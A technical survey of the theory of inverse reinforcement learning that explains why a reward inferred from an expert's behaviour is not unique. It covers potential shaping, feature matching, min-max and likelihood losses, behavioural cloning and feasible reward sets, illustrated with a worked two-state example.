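# Reward ambiguity in the theory of inverse reinforcement learning

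## How a reward is inferred from behaviour, and why the answer is not unique

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from an agent's observed behaviour in an environment that the observer knows or can explore. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a designer writes down a reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises the reward. Researchers call the observed agent the expert, whether it is a human driver, a mouse in a maze or a piece of software.

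Stuart Russell raised the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour in 1998. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave it the form that most later work has kept, in which the task is to extract the reward from behaviour that is optimal for it. They also described the main difficulty, that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal, and called it degeneracy. Later authors mostly use "degenerate" only for rewards in that set, such as zero everywhere, that do not separate the observed behaviour from any other. Russell had seen the difficulty from the start. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit him with the observation that the reward is not identifiable, meaning that the data do not determine it, even for an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

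One reason to infer a reward from behaviour is that rewards are hard to write down. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that people are uncomfortable when asked to describe their intent and much happier to demonstrate what they think is right. Most people who can drive, for example, could not write down a reward function for good driving.

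Observers use the inferred reward for different purposes. Some only want to imitate the expert. The algorithm of Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, outputs a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, though it may never recover that reward. Others want transfer, which means planning with the recovered reward in an environment whose transitions differ from those the expert faced. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, give the common example of a learner that has demonstrations from a simulator but must work in the real world, where copying the expert's actions can fail. Still others study the reward itself to explain behaviour. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), for example, use IRL to understand how animals make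 decisions in a maze.

### States, values and a small example

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, picks an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and lands in a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less (some papers use a fixed horizon of $H$ steps instead). A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of each action in each state. Its value is the discounted reward that it can expect from a given state onwards:

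$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big].$$

The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V^{\pi}(s')$ is what the agent gets by taking $a$ once and following $\pi$ afterwards. A star marks the best achievable version of each, $V^*$ and $Q^*$. The advantage $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$ measures how much worse an action is than the best one, so it is zero for optimal actions and negative for the rest. Finally, the occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

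$$d^{\pi}(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

A policy's expected return is the sum over state-action pairs of $r(s,a)$ times the pair's occupancy, divided by $1-\gamma$. The return is therefore linear in the reward, and much of the theory uses this.

A simple example has two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, two deterministic actions, stay and move, and a discount factor of $\gamma=0.5$. The reward is 1 for each step the agent spends in $s_2$ and 0 for each step in $s_1$. An optimal agent moves from $s_1$ to $s_2$ and stays there. The value of $s_2$ is therefore $1+0.5+0.25+\dots=2$, and the value of $s_1$ is $0+0.5\times 2=1$. Staying in $s_1$ for one step before moving gives $0+0.5\times 1=0.5$ instead of 1. Leaving $s_2$ and returning immediately gives $1+0.5\times 1=1.5$ instead of 2. Both mistakes have an advantage of $-0.5$. For an expert that starts in $s_1$, the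 occupancy measure is 0.5 for moving from $s_1$, 0.5 for staying in $s_2$, and 0 for the other two state-action pairs.

### Hiding the reward

Suppose the observer knows everything about this little world except the reward, and sees an expert that always moves from $s_1$ and always stays in $s_2$. Which rewards fit? Ng and Russell found the exact condition. For a reward $R$ that depends only on the state, Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

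$$(P_{\pi}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{\pi})^{-1}R\;\ge\;0\qquad\text{for every action }a,$$

where $P_\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy and $P_a$ the matrix for taking action $a$ everywhere. The factor $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is just the list of the expert's values. So in every state the expert's action must lead to a next state at least as valuable, on average, as the one any other action leads to. In the example those values are $R_1+R_2$ in $s_1$ and $2R_2$ in $s_2$, and the whole condition shrinks to $R_2\ge R_1$. Perfect knowledge of the policy yields one inequality on two numbers.

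The feasible set contains every reward that is consistent with the expert's behaviour, given the link the observer assumes between reward and behaviour. It is larger if the reward may depend on the action as well as the state, as in most recent papers. Here are four of its members.

| Reward | stay in $s_1$ | move from $s_1$ | stay in $s_2$ | move from $s_2$ | Cost of one wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
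| True | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doubled | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Shaped | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Any constant reward, including zero, is consistent with the expert's behaviour because it makes every policy optimal. Doubling a reward only changes its units, which Amin and Singh compare to counting in cents instead of dollars. They prove that multiplying a state reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant in every state, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment, and they regard this part of the ambiguity as superficial.

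They take more seriously a third cause, which is that one environment may never force the expert into the choice that would tell two rewards apart. If the expert in the example starts in $s_2$, it never leaves, so however long we watch it, we get no direct evidence of what it would do in $s_1$. Even where an optimal expert does choose, its choice shows which action is best but not by how much. If the two penalties in the last row changed from 0.5 to 50, the expert would behave exactly as before.

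Under the true reward, the agent seeks time in $s_2$. Under the shaped reward, every correct action earns zero reward, both states have value zero, and the agent merely avoids two penalties. The two rewards explain the expert's behaviour differently, yet nothing an optimal expert does in this environment can distinguish them.

### Why shaping leaves behaviour alone

The shaped reward comes from a general recipe called potential shaping. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, the potential, and add to the reward the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one:

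$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The last row of the table uses $\Phi=V^*$, which is 1 in $s_1$ and 2 in $s_2$. This makes $r'$ the advantage function, so it is 0 for the expert's actions and $-0.5$ for the others.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that no choice of $\Phi$ changes which policies are optimal. The proof is short, and Klassen (2016), in slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, sets it out step by step. Start from the Bellman equation, which the optimal action values satisfy:

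$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a').$$

Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then add and subtract $\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\Phi(s')$ on the right. Collecting terms gives

$$Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)=r'(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\max_{a'}\big[Q^*(s',a')-\Phi(s')\big].$$

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, with $Q^*-\Phi$ as the action values. For $\gamma<1$ it has only one solution, so the optimal action values under the shaped reward are $Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. Since $\Phi(s)$ does not depend on the action, shaping preserves every advantage and the ranking of actions within each state.

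Shaping also keeps nearly optimal policies nearly optimal. Along any trajectory, the $+\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})$ from one step cancels the $-\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})$ from the next, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. Every policy's return from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount, so the differences in return between policies stay the same.

Bonuses that lack this structure can produce badly wrong behaviour. Klassen quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who in 1998 rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. With a potential-based bonus, the cyclist would have lost the reward for approaching the goal when it rode away again. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the MDP, any change to the reward other than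 a potential-based bonus or a positive linear rescaling may alter the optimal policies.

The bonus $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ contains no transition probabilities when it is applied to individual transitions. Averaging it over next states to get a reward on state-action pairs, as in the table, brings in the transition probabilities of the expert's environment. This matters for transfer, because the reward still contains those probabilities when it is used in a different environment.

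### Experts who make mistakes

So far the expert has been perfect. Real ones are not, and any inference needs an assumed link between the expert's reward and its policy, the expert model. Exact optimality is the original one. A popular alternative is the soft-optimal policy, which maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\big)\Big].$$

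The weight $\lambda>0$ sets the size of the bonus. The optimal policy plays each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q^*_\lambda(s,a)/\lambda)$, where $Q^*_\lambda$ is an action value that includes future bonuses. Better actions are more likely, and every action has positive probability. A similar model applies a softmax to the ordinary optimal action values, $\pi(a|s)\propto\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\beta)$, for some $\beta>0$. An expert following this model can choose a suboptimal action now, but it values each action as if it would act optimally from the next step on.

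In the two-state world the models agree because the same two destinations can be reached from both states. With $\lambda$ or $\beta$ equal to 0.5, the expert picks the better action about 73% of the time. If $s_2$ had a third action, the soft-optimal expert would value the extra choice and go to $s_2$ more often than the other expert would.

The expert's mistakes give information about the reward. Under zero reward, the expert would pick each action half the time, and under the doubled reward it would pick the better action 88% of the time. An observer who sees the better action 73% of the time and knows $\lambda$ can therefore rule out both, along with the version with penalties of 50. An observer who doesn't know $\lambda$ can't rule out the doubled reward, because doubling $\lambda$ as well gives 73% again. Even knowing $\lambda$ doesn't rule out the shaped reward, because shaping doesn't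 change the advantages, including the soft ones.

Another approach bounds the size of the errors without assuming how they arise. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, add to an optimal expert several weaker ones, each of which falls short of the optimal value by at most a known amount in every state. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the optimal expert and use only declared bounds on return. Suppose the observer also watches an agent that never moves, and knows that its return is at most 1 below the optimum. Under the true reward, the agent earns 0 from $s_1$ and the expert earns 1, so the loss is within the bound. Doubling the reward raises the loss to 2, so the bound rules out the doubled reward. It does not rule out the zero reward, under which the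 loss is 0.

### Ambiguity and estimation error

The ambiguity above remains however much data the observer has. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines it in the limit of infinite data, where two rewards that induce the same expert behaviour still cannot be told apart. Estimation error is a separate problem, which more data reduces. For the expert that moves out of $s_1$ 73% of the time, the observed frequency after 100 visits to $s_1$ has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points. The observer infers the gap of 0.5 between the two actions from that frequency, with a standard error of about 0.11. After 10,000 visits, the standard error of the gap falls to about 0.011, but the true and the shaped reward still predict the same frequencies.

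The distinction matters for reading theorems about sample complexity, the number of observations needed to reach a given accuracy with a given probability. Metelli and colleagues prove such theorems for estimating the feasible set. Unlimited data determine that set but not the reward.

Ambiguity is sometimes harmless. Skalse and colleagues call it tolerable for a given purpose when every reward that fits the data gives the same result. If the purpose is to find an optimal policy in the same two-state world, the true, doubled and shaped rewards are interchangeable, but the zero reward is not, because an algorithm that plans with it may return any policy.

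Theorists have responded to this ambiguity in five ways. Abbeel and Ng consider it enough to match the expert's behaviour, whichever reward is used to do so. Metelli and colleagues take the whole feasible set as the answer and postpone choosing a reward. Cao and colleagues first try to establish when the reward is identifiable, for instance from demonstrations under two different discount factors. Others use a stated convention to select one reward, much as Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from its alternatives. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, keep the whole feasible set when making a decision and optimise for the worst reward in it. These positions differ on whether a guarantee excludes degenerate rewards such as zero, whether ambiguity matters when someone reuses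 the reward in a new environment, and how useful a proof of identifiability is if the expert did not behave as the model assumed.

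## The view that matching the expert's behaviour is enough

A learner that only needs to do as well as the expert, in the environment where the expert acted, does not need to know the expert's reward, however large the feasible set is. The return is linear in the occupancy measure, so a learner that matches how often the expert visits each state-action pair also matches the expert's return under any reward.

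Lazzati and Metelli make the same point with a loss function. The imitator chooses a policy, and its loss is the absolute difference between its return and the expert's under the true reward. A perfect copy has zero loss under every reward, so its worst-case loss over any set of candidate rewards is also zero. Real copies are imperfect because demonstrations are limited, so theorists have to show that a small mismatch in behaviour reduces return only slightly.

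### Matching features

A large environment has too many state-action pairs for an observer to estimate every occupancy well. Abbeel and Ng therefore assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features of the state, $R^*(s)=w^*\cdot\phi(s)$. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. In driving, one feature might record a collision and another might record that the car is in the middle lane. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted amounts of each feature that it collects:

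$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\;\Big|\;\pi\Big].$$

The expected return of $\pi$ is then $w^*\cdot\mu(\pi)$. Suppose the learner finds a policy $\tilde\pi$ whose feature expectations are within distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's. For every weight vector $w$ with $\|w\|_1\le 1$,

$$|w\cdot\mu(\tilde\pi)-w\cdot\mu(\pi_E)|\;\le\;\|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu(\pi_E)\|_2\;\le\;\epsilon.$$

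The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second uses $\|w\|_2\le\|w\|_1\le 1$. The true $w^*$ is one of these vectors, so the learner loses at most $\epsilon$ even if nobody knows which one it is.

In the two-state world, suppose one feature indicates being in $s_1$ and the other being in $s_2$. An expert that starts in $s_1$ has feature expectations $(1,1)$. A learner that moves from $s_1$ to $s_2$ only 90% of the time, and always stays in $s_2$, has about $(1.053,\,0.947)$, a Euclidean distance of 0.074 from the expert's. The learner loses 0.053 under the true reward, which is the most it can lose under any reward in the class.

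Abbeel and Ng find such a policy by guessing rewards. In each round, their algorithm looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then computes the optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the list. Once the widest margin is at most $\epsilon$, the algorithm stops, and some mixture of the listed policies, drawn once at the start of each run, has feature expectations within $\epsilon$ of the expert's. They prove that the number of rounds is at most of order $\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}$, and that

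$$m\;\ge\;\frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

expert trajectories are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability $1-\delta$. With 64 features, a tolerated loss of a tenth of the largest possible return and 95% confidence, this comes to about 100,000 trajectories. That is a lot, but the number of states does not appear in the formula. The expert also does not have to be optimal. If part of the true reward lies outside the features, the additional loss is at most proportional to the largest value of that part in any state.

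The algorithm guesses rewards only as a means of matching the expert's behaviour. In a simpler version, the weights in each round are the remaining difference between the expert's feature expectations and those of the learner's best mixture of policies. These weights shrink as the imitation improves, and a perfect imitator would end up with the zero reward.

Feature matching has its own ambiguity, because many policies can have the same feature expectations. Audiffren, Valko and colleagues (2015) call this a major disadvantage of the method in *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the only feature is speed, a learner that alternates between driving too fast and too slowly can match a steady driver's average. The two drivers are equally good under the assumed class of rewards, so the bound still holds, but it may fail if the designer has left out a feature that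 matters.

### A game over rewards

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, turned the same problem into a game. Write $J(r,\pi)$ for the expected return of $\pi$ under $r$, and let $\mathcal{R}$ be the class of rewards that the observer considers possible. The learner picks a policy, and an opponent answers with the reward in $\mathcal{R}$ that puts the learner furthest behind the expert. The learner's problem is

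$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\big[J(r,\pi_E)-J(r,\pi)\big].$$

Copying the expert keeps this gap at zero. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains $-r$ whenever it contains $r$, the learner can do no better, because a gain under $r$ is a loss under $-r$. But an observer often knows the sign of a feature's weight, for example that collisions are bad. When the signs are fixed, a policy that improves on the expert in every feature beats the expert under every reward in the class. Syed and Schapire show that their algorithm may produce a policy substantially better than the expert's. The algorithm uses multiplicative weights, a standard method for playing repeated games, and works even without an expert.

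A real learner only has the expert's average return over $n$ demonstrations, $\hat J_E(r)$. Let $\Delta_n$ be the largest error in this average over all rewards in $\mathcal{R}$, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that solves the game with the averages in place of the true returns. Then for every $r$ in $\mathcal{R}$,

$$\begin{aligned}J(r,\pi_E)-J(r,\hat\pi)&\le\max_{r'\in\mathcal{R}}\big[\hat J_E(r')-J(r',\hat\pi)\big]+\Delta_n\\&\le\max_{r'\in\mathcal{R}}\big[\hat J_E(r')-J(r',\pi_E)\big]+\Delta_n\;\le\;2\Delta_n.\end{aligned}$$

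The middle step holds because the learner could have chosen the expert's own policy, so the policy it chose does at least as well in the game it solved. For linear rewards with bounded weights, $\Delta_n$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The only assumption about the true reward is that it belongs to $\mathcal{R}$. A larger class makes this assumption more likely to hold, but it also increases $\Delta_n$ because the observer has to estimate more returns at once.

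### The min-max loss

Two well-known methods let the reward move first and give the policy an entropy bonus. They are maximum causal entropy IRL (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) and generative adversarial imitation learning (Ho and Ermon, 2016). Both start from

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\max_{\pi}\;\big[J(r,\pi)+\lambda\mathcal{H}(\pi)-J(r,\pi_E)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is the total entropy of the policy's choices. The inner maximum is the soft-optimal policy for $r$, written $\pi_r$ from here on. The loss of a reward is the amount by which this policy's return, bonus included, exceeds the expert's return.

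For linear rewards, an algorithm can reduce the loss with a simple update. Audiffren and colleagues build on a version that adds the difference between the expert's and the learner's feature counts to the reward weights. A feature's weight rises while the learner's count is below the expert's and stops changing when the two are equal. Of the policies that match the expert's counts, the method returns the one with the highest entropy, which resolves the ambiguity among policies.

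Generative adversarial imitation learning replaces the weighted features with a neural network, the discriminator, which learns to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's. The learner earns reward for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Once the two distributions of pairs match, the best discriminator gives every pair a probability of one half, so the learner's reward is constant. This happens for much the same reason that Abbeel and Ng's weights shrink to zero.

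Whether the min-max loss can distinguish a useful reward from a useless one depends on the entropy bonus. Without the bonus, the loss is the optimal return minus the expert's return under the same reward, which is never negative. The loss is zero for the zero reward, so the zero reward always solves the problem if $\mathcal{R}$ contains it. The policy in the game above is still good then, but the reward is useless.

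With the bonus, the loss ranks rewards in a different way. Let $\mathbb{P}^{\pi}$ be the probability distribution over whole trajectories that $\pi$ produces, and let $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ be the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another that is zero only when they are equal. Then Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the loss of $r$ equals

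$$\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathbb{P}^{\pi_E},\mathbb{P}^{\pi_r}\big)+\lambda\mathcal{H}(\pi_E).$$

The second term does not depend on $r$, so the loss depends on the reward only through the policy it induces. Ambiguity among rewards that induce the same policy therefore does not affect the loss. In the two-state world with $\lambda=0.5$, the soft-optimal expert picks the better action 73% of the time. For this expert, the discounted version of the formula gives the following.

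| Reward | Better action under $\pi_r$ | Loss above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| True | 73% | 0 |
| Shaped | 73% | 0 |
| Doubled | 88% | 0.083 |
| Zero | 50% | 0.111 |

The true and the shaped reward tie, and an imitator has no reason to prefer either.

### Likelihood, luck and fast rates

A more familiar way to fit a reward is maximum likelihood, which chooses the reward whose soft-optimal policy makes the expert's recorded actions most probable. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that with unlimited data this is the same problem as minimising the min-max loss. Their proof starts from the formula for the soft-optimal policy, $\lambda\log\pi_r(a|s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, where $Q$ and $V$ are the optimal values with future bonuses included. They work with a fixed horizon of $H$ steps and no discounting, so $Q(s_h,a_h)$ is the reward at step $h$ plus the expected value of the next state. Summing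 over a trajectory makes most of the values cancel and leaves

$$\underbrace{J^*_\lambda(r)-\sum_{h=1}^{H}r_h(s_h,a_h)}_{\text{min-max loss}}+\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\delta_h\;=\;\underbrace{-\lambda\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\pi_r(a_h|s_h)}_{\lambda\,\times\text{ negative log-likelihood}}.$$

Here $J^*_\lambda(r)$ is the best achievable return including the bonus. The term $\delta_h$ measures luck as the value of the state that actually came next minus the value the agent could expect after its action. For $h=0$, it is the value of the starting state minus the average value over starting states.

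On unlimited data, the two losses differ only by the factor $\lambda$, because luck averages out to zero whatever the policy. The same is true on a finite dataset if the transitions and the starting state are deterministic, because then there is no luck. Otherwise a further difference remains.

- The min-max loss is always convex in the reward, so an algorithm that goes downhill reaches a minimum. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a two-step environment with random transitions in which the likelihood loss is not convex. At the midpoint between two rewards it is 1.64, against 1.29 and 1.48 at the ends.
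- Shaping no longer drops out of the min-max loss exactly. It changes the values of states and with them the luck term, so two rewards that induce the same policy can have different losses on the same data. The difference is pure noise and fades as the data grow. The likelihood loss never distinguishes the two.

The main statistical results concern linear rewards with $d$ weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that two errors fall in proportion to $1/n$ once the number of trajectories $n$ is large enough. The first is the KL divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learner's, beyond the minimum the class allows. The second is the squared error in the weights, measured in a norm discussed below. In earlier IRL results, the first error fell as $1/\sqrt n$, with quadratic dependence on the horizon, and the weights were recovered only if the data covered all states uniformly.

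The faster rate comes from the curvature of the loss. A finite dataset changes the loss only by adding a small linear term, because the expert's measured feature totals are off by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$. Since the loss is curved, this term moves the minimum by a proportional distance, and the true loss at the new point exceeds its minimum by an amount proportional to the square of that distance, which is of order $1/n$. Most of the technical work is showing that the curvature can't change too quickly near the minimum. The argument also holds when the expert isn't soft-optimal for any reward in the class, in which case the learner approaches the best fit in the class.

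They also prove that no method can do much better, even if the observer already knows the true weights to within an arbitrarily small neighbourhood. Once $n$ is large enough, every estimator has, for some weights in that neighbourhood, a squared error of at least a constant times $\lambda d/n$ with probability at least one half. This lower bound matches the upper bound, up to logarithmic factors, when the expert fits the model and the transitions are deterministic. When the transitions are random, their randomness makes the upper bound larger. Maximum likelihood might close the gap, but it may be hard to compute because its loss is not convex. It is still unknown whether any algorithm is both statistically optimal and practical to run.

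### What the error in the weights leaves out

The norm in these theorems is called the Hessian norm because it weights error in each direction by the curvature of the loss in that direction. The squared error is $(\hat\theta-\theta_\star)^\top\mathsf{H}\,(\hat\theta-\theta_\star)$, where $\hat\theta$ is the estimate, $\theta_\star$ is the best weights in the class, and $\mathsf{H}$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The curvature is zero in exactly those directions that leave the soft-optimal trajectories unchanged, which are mostly directions of potential shaping.

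Suppose an observer in the two-state world fits two weights, one on the true reward and one on the shaping bonus, which is the difference between the shaped and true rows of the table in the previous section. The curvature along the first weight is about 0.2, so an error of 0.1 in it adds 0.002 to the squared error, but an error of 1,000 in the second weight adds nothing. To rule this out, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume positive curvature in every direction. They note that without this assumption, the analysis still works if it is restricted to the directions with positive curvature.

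Directions with little curvature are also a problem. A feature that matters only in states the policy rarely reaches adds little curvature to the loss, so the estimate of its weight can be far off even when the error in the Hessian norm is small. Converting the bound into an ordinary distance between weights requires dividing by the smallest curvature, and the number of trajectories needed before the bound applies also grows with the inverse of that curvature. The $1/n$ rate applies only to the part of the reward that shows up in behaviour. An imitator needs only that part, but the theorem doesn't establish that the full reward is recovered.

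### Whether to infer a reward at all

Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action from the state, without inferring a reward or needing the environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that maximum-likelihood cloning over any class of policies (with bounded log-probabilities) is equivalent to min-max IRL over the rewards $r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)$. This equivalence holds on finite data even when transitions are random. Under such a reward, the policy $\pi$ is soft-optimal and every state has value zero. In the two-state world, the reward is $-0.157$ for the better action and $-0.657$ for the worse one, which is the shaped reward minus a constant. So one can compute a reward from a cloned policy, but it contains no information that the policy did not.

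The case against cloning used to be that small mistakes lead the learner into unfamiliar states, where it makes more of them. The standard analysis bounds the loss by a term of order $BH/n$, where $B$ is the largest possible total reward. When rewards accrue at every step, $B$ is $H$ and the loss grows with the square of the horizon. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of this was an artefact of the loss function and its analysis. If the learner maximises the log-likelihood over a finite class of policies $\Pi$ that contains a deterministic expert $\pi_E$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

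$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;8B\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The bound depends on the horizon only through $B$ and the size of the class. The proof counts whole trajectories. The learner loses at most $B$ on any trajectory where it ever disagrees with the expert, and the chance of a disagreement is the same whichever of them is in control, since the two runs coincide until the first difference. Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that the loss, with rewards normalised, did not grow with the horizon.

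The bound holds for every reward with total at most $B$ and requires neither a class $\mathcal{R}$ nor a model of the expert's motives, but it assumes that $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy. Foster and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $H/n$ for deterministic experts when rewards accrue at every step. This lower bound holds even if the learner knows the environment's transitions and can question the expert while learning, so knowing the environment does not improve the worst case for general classes of policies. Other researchers have shown that known transitions help in more specific settings, such as policies that can change at every step.

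Foster and colleagues prove that, for a random expert, the return gap cannot in general shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$. This limit applies in the setting of the fast rates above, because soft-optimal experts are always random. A KL divergence of order $1/n$ translates into a return gap of order $1/\sqrt n$, which the game bound already gave for rewards in the class. The fast rates therefore add less than they seem to if only the return matters. They are more informative about how closely the learner's whole distribution of trajectories follows the expert's.

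Inferring a reward can give an imitator a better description of the policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare a $d$-dimensional linear class of rewards with a $d$-dimensional log-linear class of policies, and find a rate of order $d/n$ for both when transitions are deterministic. They conclude that, computation aside, IRL is preferable when the expert's reward is simple but its policy is hard to write down, and cloning is preferable in the opposite case. In Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment, for example, 64 weights specify the reward, while a table of the policy needs an action for each of 16,384 cells.

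The other possible gain comes from knowledge of the environment. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied imitation with continuous actions, as in robotics, and found that a broad family of methods that ignore the dynamics, including cloning with smooth policies, can have errors that grow exponentially with the horizon. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that the game bound avoids this problem because it compares returns directly and doesn't require the learner to reproduce the distribution of trajectories. With an entropy bonus, the bound becomes $2\Delta_n$ plus $\lambda$ times the largest difference in entropy between any two policies, so a bonus weight of order $1/\sqrt n$ preserves the rate. The bound still requires the true reward to lie in $\mathcal{R}$. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025) use the same approach for learners that must explore an unknown environment with linear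 structure, and their guarantee also applies to the policy, not the reward.

### The terms of the guarantee

The game form of the guarantee is that, with high probability, the learner's expected return is close to the expert's under every reward in $\mathcal{R}$, for the same transitions, starting distribution and horizon or discount factor. The learner has the expert's weaknesses too, unless $\mathcal{R}$ is one-sided enough for it to do better. Since the guarantee covers only expected return, a learner that mixes reckless runs with timid ones can satisfy it. If the true reward lies outside $\mathcal{R}$, the loss can be larger by an amount that depends on how far outside it is.

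The condition on the starting distribution is easy to overlook. Suppose the expert in the two-state world starts in $s_2$ and stays there. A learner that always stays where it is matches the expert perfectly, whether judged by the game, the likelihood or the feature expectations. If the same learner starts in $s_1$ in an otherwise unchanged world, it stays there forever and earns 0, when moving would have earned 1. To choose correctly in $s_1$, the learner needs some information about which rewards are consistent with the demonstrations, which the guarantee for imitation does not provide.

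## The view that the whole set of consistent rewards should be the answer

The learner at the end of the previous section had seen an expert stay in $s_2$ and had no basis for choosing in $s_1$. The feasible set gives it one, at least if the reward depends only on the state. An optimal expert that stays in $s_2$ implies $R_2\ge R_1$, so under every consistent reward, moving out of $s_1$ is at least as good as staying. If the reward may also depend on the action, the set also contains rewards under which staying in $s_1$ is better. One of them is 0.9 for staying in $s_1$, $-1$ for leaving $s_2$ and zero elsewhere. Under that reward, the expert stays in $s_2$ because the penalty for leaving outweighs the later reward in $s_1$, but an agent that starts in $s_1$ should stay there.

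Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, made the feasible set, which contains every reward consistent with the expert's behavior, the object that IRL should estimate. Earlier algorithms mostly chose one reward by some criterion, such as the widest margin between the expert and its alternatives, or the highest entropy. Even with unlimited data, two correct algorithms could return different rewards, and their guarantees measured different things. An environment and an expert policy determine exactly one feasible set, so an estimate of it has a definite error that a theorem can bound.

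Leaving the choice of reward for later also means that a user who comes to prefer another selection rule does not have to collect the data again. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aimed at the whole set of consistent rewards because they wanted a dataset from which any IRL algorithm could recover a good reward, whatever its selection rule.

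### A formula for every consistent reward

Ng and Russell's condition tests whether a given reward is consistent with the expert. Metelli and colleagues found in 2021 a formula that generates all the consistent ones. Take any function $V$ of the state and any table of penalties $\zeta$, and set

$$r(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s')-\zeta(s,a),$$

where $\zeta(s,a)\ge 0$, and $\zeta(s,a)=0$ for every action that the expert takes in $s$ with positive probability.

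Every feasible reward $r$ has this form. Let $V$ be its optimal value function $V^*$. By definition $r(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V^*(s')$, and $Q^*$ is $V^*$ plus the advantage. The advantage is zero for an optimal expert's actions and at most zero for the rest, so we can take $\zeta$ to be minus the advantage. Conversely, suppose $r$ is built from any $V$ and any allowed penalties $\zeta$. Then $r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s')=V(s)-\zeta(s,a)$. The maximum of this over actions is $V(s)$, because the expert takes at least one action and that action has no penalty. So $V$ is the unique solution of the Bellman equation for $r$, and the expert is optimal for $r$ because its actions attain the maximum.

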